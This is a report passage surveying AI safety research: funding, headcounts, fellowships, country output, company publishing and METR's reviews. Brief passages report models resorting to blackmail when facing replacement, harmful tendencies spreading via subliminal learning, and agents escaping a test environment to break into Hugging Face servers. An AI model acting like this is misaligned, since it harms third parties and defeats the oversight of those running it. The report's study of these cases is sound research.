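| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m |

The money could stop, as some of it did when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had promised well over $100 million to AI safety and other causes. It collapsed too, and some recipients had to give up projects or return money.

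A second worry is that one organisation's opinions could become the whole field's. Coefficient's staff are planning for powerful AI to arrive soon, and in its latest call for new organisations, Coefficient automatically filters out proposals that don't concern catastrophic risks. Few people decide on its grants, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, compared with about $36 million for the whole Alignment Project.

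Coefficient responds partly that speed is worth the risk and partly that it wants other funders to contribute. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it reports directing over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the previous year's amount. That figure covers all its causes, however, and Coefficient's staff still advise on where the money goes. More funders independent of Coefficient are also appearing. If every funder in the table gives what Manifund expects, Coefficient's share will drop to 54% in 2026 even as its own giving more than doubles.

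That drop is less certain than it looks. The OpenAI Foundation, which would be the second-largest funder, had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November. Some of the funds also share a donor. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and has put money into another of the new funds.

Small grants to unknown people have also become harder to get from one of the usual sources, the Long-Term Future Fund. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, but its public records show only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the announcement of its successor, argues that early-stage work needs many more funders and evaluators, because most new projects will fail and it is hard to predict which will succeed.

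The concentration of funding matters more for some researchers than for others. If Coefficient stopped funding this research, most of the people who wrote those 2,328 papers would probably carry on, since they don't appear to depend on it. Redwood and FAR.AI would have to find another donor with tens of millions of dollars to give. Many of the likeliest donors are AI companies or people who became rich from them, and taking their money would make independent groups financially dependent on the industry they are supposed to check.

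## Who does the research

Most people who have recently written safety papers work outside the organisations that specialise in AI safety. This makes it hard to say how many safety researchers there are, because the usual headcounts cover little beyond those organisations.

### Counting the specialists

The main estimates of how many people work on AI safety come from Stephen McAleese, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. In a discussion there titled *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he estimated the total at about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Two people who each spend half the week on safety count as one FTE. The growth rates in the table are calculated from his figures.

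| Type of work | 2022 | September 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Policy, governance and other work | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

For the 2025 estimate, McAleese used web searches and Google's Gemini to find 70 technical organisations and 45 others. He then looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and guessed how many people there worked on safety. The technical organisations range from researchers working alone to the British AI Security Institute, with 50 people.

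McAleese also fitted a curve to the number of technical staff from 2010 to 2025. It rises by 21% a year, doubling about every three and a half years. That rate is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since the year it was founded. It counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, for example. Overcounting the early years makes later growth look slower. A reader who knew the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were then working on the risks of advanced AI. The curve shows about 50, and McAleese agreed that this was too high.

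The doubling from 300 to 600 has a different weakness, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list missed. The organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 have 370 to 400 technical staff, depending on which of two entries for the same group is counted. If they had as many in 2022, the technical field grew by only about half in three years, though it grew by more if they have hired since.

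New organisations account for much of the increase. About 240 of the technical staff, or two in five, work at places founded in 2023 or later. Besides the British institute, the largest are METR (31 people), which measures what AI systems can do; Goodfire (29), an interpretability company; and Apollo Research (19), which tests models for deception.

The most serious objection came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, who pointed out that McAleese had counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, while many academics do safety research without using that label. McAleese had also counted only 10 people at the researcher's own centre, when the true number was about 18. He accepted the point and gave the example of a language-model researcher who spends part of the week on ordinary benchmarks and the rest on new alignment methods.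 His list leaves such a person out completely.

Other errors make the count too high. McAleese counted 25 people at a Cambridge research centre, but one of its staff thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very powerful AI. The omissions are probably larger than these overcounts and may be growing. McAleese suspects that the number of academics working on safety has risen faster than the number of people at new organisations.

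Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. If technical staff kept growing at 21% to 26% a year, there would have been about 730 to 760 by September. Olson (2026) guessed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on safety at the AI companies alone might fit on one transatlantic flight.

### Why papers grew faster than staff

The number of technical specialists roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, while the number of safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR rose about fifteenfold, from 48 to 744. Silva and Oduro found a similarly steep rise across ten conferences. If the specialists had written all the safety papers at the three main conferences, their output would have risen from one paper a year for every six people to more than one per person. Conference papers usually had several authors in both years.

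This is because outsiders' output rose even faster than the specialists'. By 2026, only 16% of safety papers had a link to a specialist organisation or funder in their affiliations or acknowledgments.

An organisation's link to a paper can be slight, so the compilers of that count also used a language model to classify each paper by the organisation, if any, that led it. MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, led the most papers (48), followed by Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal (46), and Google DeepMind (42). Together they led about 6% of the 2,328 papers published since 2019.

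Companies account for more papers when any author's affiliation counts. Google DeepMind then has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. The totals are higher because company researchers often advise or join projects that someone else runs. A paper by four university researchers and one person from Google DeepMind, for example, counts toward the company's total in the second ranking but not in the first. By either ranking, the three companies' conference papers are a small part of the field, at most 232 papers or 10% of the total, and fewer if some papers had authors from more than one of the companies.

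The first ranking also favours some organisations over others. A training programme could count as the leader even if the paper mentioned it only in the acknowledgments, which helps MATS. If an Anthropic researcher supplies the idea for a MATS fellow's paper and supervises the work, the method may still credit MATS with leading it. The compilers say their model also tended to favour organisations other than companies, and that this raised Mila's figure. MATS's lead of two papers over Mila therefore means very little.

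Their list can't show who the outsiders are, but other data suggest that many work in the field only briefly. Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 authors on 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 2020 to 2025, and only 22% had written more than one. Among the 9,634 people whose papers were all on the safety side, only 13% had. Some of those with only one paper are students who will publish again, and the data stop before the last two big conferences of 2025. Even so, a field with so many one-time authors is very different from the one on McAleese's list.

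People who write only one safety paper can together contribute a lot of work. If each of the roughly 8,400 safety authors with a single paper had spent three months on it, they would have put in 2,100 years of work over the six years, as much as 350 people working full time. The three months is an assumption, and Roytburg and Miller define safety broadly enough to include much research on robustness. Still, even an accurate count of specialists could miss a large part of the effort.

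The same data give a rough idea of how many people work on ethics, which is hard to estimate from McAleese's lists. Roytburg and Miller found 7,264 authors who had written only on ethics, or about three for every four on the safety side. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were within one of the two fields.

The separation may be less strict than that figure suggests, because 51% of authors with at least two papers used keywords from both fields. But a single mention of "fairness" in an abstract can put a safety researcher in this group, so the true amount of movement between the fields is probably somewhere between what the two figures suggest. A few people account for much of that movement, and 5% of the papers supply more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

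### Fellowships

Newcomers who want to specialise in safety often start with a fellowship, a short period of paid research under an experienced mentor. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) ran a ten-week programme from late September to early December 2026. Its mentors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and elsewhere. Each fellow received $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. MATS now takes three groups a year.

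Applicants choose particular mentors as well as the programme. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant's diary of several applications, records 22 hours spent on MATS: 4 on the general form, 13 on questions from individual mentors, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a trial piece of work. MATS also asked for two references. The applicant had heard that MATS accepts 5% to 8% of applicants, but many programmes accept fewer than 3%.

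These percentages exaggerate how hard it is to get into the field, because the same people apply to several programmes. If 100 people all apply to the same five programmes, each with four places, every programme accepts 4% of its applicants, but up to 20 of the 100 people get a place. Selection also depends partly on luck. Some programmes receive thousands of applications and have little time to read each one, and even the best ways of assessing candidates predict only moderately well who will do good work. Some programmes leave places empty despite the number of applicants.

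AI companies run their own fellowships. OpenAI's pilot, in which its staff mentor outside researchers, runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Anthropic has a similar programme. In one project its fellows worked on, models from several companies resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals.

Another group of Anthropic fellows studied what they called subliminal learning. They had a model that was fond of owls write sequences of numbers. A second model, trained on those numbers, became fond of owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with birds. Harmful tendencies could spread the same way, even after the researchers carefully filtered the data. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model. This matters because developers often train one model on another's output, and a filter for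 bad content would have nothing to remove.

By one estimate from spring 2026, between 2,000 and 2,500 people would finish research fellowships during the year, around twice McAleese's figure for the whole workforce in 2025. Fellowships are short, however. If each were full time and lasted ten weeks, the fellows together would do about as much work in a year as 380 to 480 permanent staff. Many programmes are part time, and some people do more than one.

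It is less clear how many fellows stay in the field. MATS reports that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded organisations, such as Apollo Research. These figures may not hold for other programmes or later fellows, because MATS is one of the most prestigious programmes and its early fellows entered a much less crowded field.

Other programmes probably can't match that rate in 2026. If 80% of this year's fellows stayed, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people, but McAleese's estimates imply that technical organisations added about 100 jobs a year between 2022 and 2025. Universities and AI companies can take some of the others, and some fellows are students who will go back to their degrees. Unless hiring speeds up sharply, though, many will have to leave or do safety research alongside another job. Those with another job would join the outsiders,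 and a headcount of specialists would not include them.

### The shortage of mentors

Most fellows are early in their careers and need advice on which problems are worth working on and when to give up on an idea, but few people have the experience to give it. Interviews with hiring managers suggest that this shortage also affects who gets a job afterwards. Without enough senior staff to supervise beginners, organisations look for recruits who can already work alone.

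This makes the problem hard to fix. A new organisation can hire ten recent fellows in a few months, but it can't produce someone with ten years' experience, and hardly anyone had worked on frontier safety for that long when ChatGPT came out. If each mentor could take five fellows a year, training 2,000 to 2,500 of them would require 400 to 500 mentors. That is most of the 600 technical specialists McAleese counted, many of whom are fairly new themselves. Researchers from companies and universities fill some of the gap, but mentoring takes time away from their own research.

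AI systems may be making the mismatch worse. They now do much of the coding and routine experimental work that organisations used to give beginners, so employers need fewer junior staff and more people who can choose the questions and judge the answers. AI could also let a mentor supervise more people, but so far employers mostly report wanting more senior staff.

Research managers are especially hard to find. They keep several projects on track and help junior researchers plan their work. A good one could raise a whole team's output without being an outstanding researcher, but the fellowships mainly select people for research ability. Information security has a similar gap. Almost half of the AI company jobs on one well-known careers site for the field asked for security skills, but very few safety programmes teach them.

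More money won't remove these shortages quickly, because training a supervisor takes much longer than funding another fellowship place. Bringing in experienced people from nearby subjects takes less training. A professor who has spent 15 years on computer security already knows how to run a research group and needs to learn only the new topic. Many of the outsiders who wrote the recent papers may have moved from nearby subjects in this way, but the paper counts don't record authors' careers.

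### Which countries the papers come from

The United States has produced more safety research than any other country, but sources differ on how far ahead it is and whether it still leads. ETO, which also counts journal articles and preprints, found that 30% of safety articles from 2018 to 2023 had an author at an American organisation, compared with 18% for Europe and 12% for China. Among the most cited tenth of articles from each year, the American share was 44%, China's was 18% and Europe's was 17%.

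Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford published the most safety articles. Tsinghua University in Beijing came fifth and was the only institution in the top ten outside the United States.

ETO's figures probably understate China's contribution, because they leave out articles published only in Chinese and some records don't list the authors' countries. Even so, Chinese researchers accounted for a smaller share of safety research than of other AI subjects that ETO counted the same way. The missing Chinese-language articles can't easily explain that difference unless Chinese safety researchers are less likely than other Chinese AI researchers to publish in English.

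Stanford HAI reports that American authors had more than twice as many responsible AI papers as Chinese authors in 2024 at the six conferences it covers, but that Chinese authors had more in 2025.

| Country | 2024, as first published | 2024, as later revised | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 669 | 788 | 394 |
| China | 268 | 322 | 812 |
| All responsible AI papers | 1,278 | 1,278 | 1,521 |

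Singapore came third in 2025 with 112 papers, followed by the United Kingdom with 103 and Hong Kong, which Stanford HAI lists separately from China, with 98. The United States still has the largest total for 2019 to 2025.

Part of the reversal probably comes from a change in screening method. Stanford HAI said in its 2025 edition that people had checked every paper its keyword search found. For the next edition, people checked only the papers with the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias", and a language model helped screen the rest. The yearly totals up to 2024 are the same in both editions, so the new method seems to have affected only the 2025 papers. If so, the method changed in the same year that China overtook the United States.

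If American authors had kept their 2024 share, they would have had about 940 papers in 2025 instead of 394. To explain the whole shift, the new screening would have had to reject hundreds of American papers while accepting far more Chinese ones, and nothing about the keywords suggests that it would.

A more likely problem is how Stanford HAI assigns papers to countries. Between the two editions, the 2024 figures rose by 18% for the United States and 20% for China, although the total number of papers stayed the same. Stanford HAI must therefore have changed its rule or its data on where authors work, and it doesn't explain its method in either edition. The 2025 records may lack affiliations for many American authors, whose papers would then be left out of the American count but still included in the total.

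ETO's results have shifted in a similar way. Between its last two editions, the American share fell from 30% to 21%, and the number of American articles fell from about 13,500 to under 12,000. Both editions cover six years, and the newer one replaces 2018, when there was little safety research, with 2024, when there was much more. The American number should therefore have gone up, so most of the drop must come from changes in the database or the classifier.

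China may still have overtaken the United States at these conferences, though the change was probably less abrupt than it appears in the figures. A fair test would use the same method to find papers, and the same rule to assign them to countries, for every year since 2019.

McAleese's headcount is even less useful for comparing countries. His technical list includes only one group in mainland China, a ten-person team at Peking University, and the critic from Berkeley named Chinese research institutes as its clearest omission. Some of the apparent outsiders writing safety papers are therefore probably full-time safety researchers at Chinese universities, left off the lists of specialists because the people who compiled them know American and British organisations best.

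## What AI companies publish and withhold

At most a tenth of the safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences have an author from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. This share is a poor measure of how much safety research the companies do, because they publish some of it in other forms and keep some private.

### Why companies do safety research

Some safety research makes products better. RLHF began as safety research and helped produce a chatbot that people would pay for. A bank won't put a chatbot on its website if customers can easily get it to give illegal advice.

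*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, discusses two other commercial motives. One is reputation, since a company with a good safety record can probably attract customers and staff more easily. The other is regulation. If the law requires a company to explain how its system reached a decision, for example, the company needs research on explanation.

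The effect on recruitment is hard to measure. In May 2024, Lazzaro (2024) wrote in Fortune that distrust of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI, moved to Anthropic that month.

Delaney and colleagues write that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important reason for founding all three companies. They left this motive out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how it would affect the companies' choice of topics, and because companies may care more about profit as the sums involved grow.

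If companies choose what to publish mainly for commercial reasons, they are likely to publish a lot on problems their products already have and little on problems that only later systems might cause.

### Why they keep some of it private

Companies may withhold safety research because it can also make a model more capable, and a competitor could copy it. Publication can also help attackers. For example, a paper on how a company's filter recognises questions about nerve agents would help someone trying to get past the filter. Delaney and colleagues add that companies may not publish because writing a paper takes work.

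Companies have more reason to withhold research on some topics than on others. Interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, while some research on resisting attacks is safer to keep secret. A company that publishes few papers on defending its models may therefore still be doing a lot of work on it.

Companies may also worry about being sued. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company's records of conversations could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, has faced lawsuits alleging that its bots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. If it studied how many users become dependent on its bots, the results would be useful to researchers, but the lawyers suing the company could also use them. This argument is based on incentives and doesn't show how often companies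 have withheld findings for legal reasons.

More direct evidence of commercial secrecy came in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was slowing its research releases to protect its competitive position. Strauss and colleagues also found that the company published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, the steepest drop among the institutions they studied. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which don't sell chatbots, so gaps in the data may explain part of the drop.

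### Which topics companies favor

Delaney and colleagues searched company websites and a preprint server for safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They kept papers that appeared on a company's website or had a first author from one of the companies, and included only technical research that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 papers, about 31 a year across the three companies, and assigned each to a single topic.

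| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design, such as proofs of how a system will behave | 2 | 3% |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Deliberately creating small examples of misbehavior to study | 1 | 1% |
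| Safety of many interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

Human feedback ranks first, which fits the commercial explanation. Interpretability fits less well because it did little to improve chatbots in those years. It may rank second partly because companies have little reason to keep it secret and partly because some of their researchers worry about the same risks as the founders.

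The study covers only 80 papers, so even a small error can affect its findings. A coding mistake in the first version left out some relevant papers, and Delaney and colleagues had to publish a correction.

They also predicted that companies would gain little further incentive to work on three of the neglected topics: small examples of misbehavior, interacting systems and safety by design. This has proved only partly correct. Experiments by Anthropic's fellows on blackmail and subliminal learning come close to the study of small examples of misbehavior, and Google DeepMind has helped fund outside research on interacting systems.

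Strauss and colleagues counted far more papers by using a broader definition. They collected generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 that had at least one author at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) or six leading American universities. They used a language model to pick out papers on safety and reliability, a category that included privacy, security and bias. They found 383 among the companies' 2,540 papers (15%) and 795 among the universities' 6,899 (12%).

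Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Almost all the research on ethics and bias came from universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks that appear once people use a system. For this comparison, they divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

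| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Flattery, persuasion and similar behavior | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |

The universities published 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, but about six for every company paper on medicine or misinformation. The exception is research on invented facts and coding errors, which made up about twice as large a share of company papers as of university papers. Paying customers notice such mistakes quickly, so this too fits the commercial explanation.

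Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of AI in use, but the universities did only a little better, with 6% of their papers on these subjects compared with 4% for the companies. The search was also crude, as it would count a paper on predicting share prices under finance, and only 18% of the finance papers were about safety or reliability. It could also miss a paper on lonely users that didn't contain a word such as "addictive" or "persuasion".

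Counting papers also understates the companies' influence. Their generative AI papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. On safety and reliability alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

### What share of company research is about safety

No systematic count of company safety research seems to exist for 2026. The closest is a forum post, Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which covers publications up to 2025. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic.

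The fall in the share of Anthropic's publications that are about safety may not be real. One reader pointed out that the company posts much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, which Finke hadn't searched. Anthropic has also had more products to write about in recent years, which would lower that share even if it did as much safety research as before.

Another reader raised the more serious problem that companies rarely publish research on making their best models more capable. Suppose a company has 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects, and publishes 50 of each. Safety would make up half of its publications but only a tenth of its research. Outsiders would need the companies' internal records to work out the true share.

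### System cards and risk reports

AI companies report much of their safety testing in system cards, long documents that they release with new models. A system card may describe hundreds of tests, but neither the study by Strauss and colleagues nor the conference counts included these documents.

Some of this work comes from outsiders. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, includes METR's summary of its assessment of how well the model could do AI research (METR, 2026). METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. METR wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic did not pay for the work.

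Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it presents evidence and argues that the danger from its models is low. An early report, from summer 2025, covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would take harmful actions on their own. Anthropic called this risk very low but not negligible. It gave METR drafts with and without redactions, as described in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

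These reviews work somewhat like peer review, and they can be critical. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of Anthropic's main pieces of evidence was a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers. The report also relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published.

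The disagreement over the August report was narrower. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic decides who can do the review and can remove confidential information from it. At a journal, the editor picks the reviewers and the author can't delete parts of their comments. If Anthropic removes something from METR's review, METR may say so and say whether its findings depend on what was removed.

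### An assessment the public cannot check

These limits matter most for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems start to improve their successors very quickly, safety researchers will have less time to find problems in each new system.

METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They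 guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

Part of the evidence is public. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

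Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't examine that evidence to judge for themselves whether METR should have settled on a figure near 2 instead of 1.4.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

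*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies disclose overall about their foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, that developers can adapt to many uses. Each company gets one point for each item it discloses adequately, such as where its training data came from, up to 100 points.

| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
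|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, public documents for six | 40 (40.69 unrounded) | 95 |

The averages are not directly comparable. Much of the rise in 2024 came from information that companies first disclosed when the researchers asked them to submit reports. For 2025, the researchers rewrote many of the items and added companies such as Alibaba and xAI. Several important companies, including Anthropic, did not submit a report that year.

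Most of the companies scored in both years also lost points, so the new companies don't explain the whole fall. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, but Google lost only 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Harder items could account for the smaller losses. Some companies clearly became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025.

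Companies usually reported tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model trained on the questions can score well on a safety test without being safe.

### How many people at the companies work on safety

Olson's March 2026 column compared the companies' safety staff to the passengers on one transatlantic flight, based on a count that Olson called a rough estimate. The figures are behind a paywall, but a news digest, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, reports them as about 373 safety staff out of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It puts OpenAI's safety staff at around 200 and xAI's at two or three.

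This is weak evidence because it is a second-hand summary of a columnist's tally, whose counting method is undisclosed, according to Mentat. Safety staff could include people who study alignment, test models for weaknesses, block abusive users or write policy, and counting or leaving out one of these groups could change the total a lot. The four companies do not appear to have replied publicly to the figures.

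The percentage of staff working on safety also depends on how many other people a company hires. Epoch AI found that over a year, jobs in sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Job advertisements don't show whom a company employs, but these suggest that both companies' sales teams are growing quickly. If a company with 3.4% of its staff in safety hired 20 safety researchers and 1,000 salespeople, it would do more safety research, but the percentage would fall.

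### Two disputes at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups. Sam Altman, its chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do on safety and said it was committed to doing so.

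That August, a former OpenAI researcher estimated that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term safety of highly capable AI had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). The departures must have disrupted projects, but they don't show that safety research shrank overall. Leike continued the same kind of work at Anthropic, and the share of OpenAI's posts about safety rose in Finke's count.

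The second dispute was about sharing information with outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By early October OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

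ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, includes both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three of them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni, who had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. They feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part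 of his job, and had given him no further details. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whether they exposed a real secret or only shared what METR needed for its investigation.

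## How much of the growth ChatGPT explains

Safety research has grown since ChatGPT's release, but that growth may have started earlier or have another cause. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) calls the recent surge in AI papers of every kind a "ChatGPT effect". If ChatGPT caused the growth in safety research, the number of safety papers should have jumped only once researchers had time to respond, and it should have risen well beyond what earlier growth would have produced.

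### When a reaction could appear

Researchers finish a conference paper months before it appears. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the NeurIPS conference was under way, with papers submitted by 19 May, according to its *Important Dates and Deadlines*. ICLR had already closed submissions for its 2023 meeting, and ICML did so soon after Christmas.

| Conference | Papers due | Time from ChatGPT's release |
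|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | 19 May 2022 | Six months before |
| ICLR 2023 | 28 September 2022 | Nine weeks before |
| ICML 2023 | 26 January 2023 | Eight weeks after |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 17 May 2023 | Five and a half months after |
| ICLR 2024 | 28 September 2023 | Ten months after |

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* set a May deadline, the first that left enough time to plan, run and write up a substantial project on ChatGPT. But ICLR and ICML accounted for just over half of the papers at the three conferences in 2023, so most of that year's research began before ChatGPT existed. ICLR's next deadline came ten months after ChatGPT's release, so 2024 was the first year in which researchers could respond fully at all three conferences.

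In the count limited to these three conferences, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 1.0% in 2022 to 1.5% in 2023, then jumped to 4.2% in 2024.

ETO found an especially big jump a year earlier, in 2023. The two results are compatible because ETO also counts preprints, which researchers can post as soon as they finish writing. Someone who tested ChatGPT in February 2023 could have posted a preprint that spring and presented the work at a conference in 2024. But ETO defines safety much more broadly, so its 2023 jump may include a lot of work that has little to do with chatbots.

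### What the earlier trend predicts

Safety's share was already rising before ChatGPT. To see where that growth would have led by 2025, assume that the share kept growing at the same yearly rate:

share in 2025 = share in 2022 × (yearly growth factor)³

Safety papers rose from 0.33% of accepted papers in 2019 (9 of 2,701) to 0.96% in 2022 (48 of 4,998). The share grew by a factor of 2.88, or about 42% a year. At that rate, it would have reached 2.8% in 2025, or 339 of the 12,249 papers that the conferences accepted.

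Starting from 2020 gives a much lower figure. Safety accounted for 26 of 3,669 papers that year (0.71%), and its share grew by only 16% a year to reach 0.96% in 2022. At that rate, it would have reached 0.96% × 1.16³ = 1.5% in 2025, or 186 papers.

| Year | Actual safety papers | Projected from 2019–2022 | Projected from 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 90 (1.4%) | 74 (1.1%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 173 (1.9%) | 116 (1.3%) |
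| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 339 (2.8%) | 186 (1.5%) |

The 2023 figure is only slightly above the higher projection, which fits the deadlines. By 2025 there were 2.2 to 4 times as many safety papers as the earlier trend would have produced.

These projections rest on very few papers. If the classifier had wrongly included five of the nine papers from 2019, the same method would project 763 safety papers for 2025, which is more than the actual number and would leave no extra growth to attribute to ChatGPT. If it had missed five papers instead, the projection would be 218. Starting from 2020 makes the projection less sensitive to such errors, since adding or removing five papers keeps it between 143 and 256. The break from the trend is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

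Both projections also use the conferences' actual size. The conferences grew by about 23% a year from 2019 to 2022 and by 35% a year afterwards. If ChatGPT caused some of that acceleration, it added more safety papers than this comparison shows.

### Ethics papers as a comparison

Silva and Oduro counted 1,282 safety papers in 2025. If safety papers had grown only as fast as ethics papers at the same conferences, there would have been about 130. Anything that helped both fields equally, such as larger conferences, more students or a general interest in AI's harms, can't explain why safety grew so much faster. But the comparison can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other causes that mainly helped safety, such as the alarm and money that followed the public warnings of 2023.

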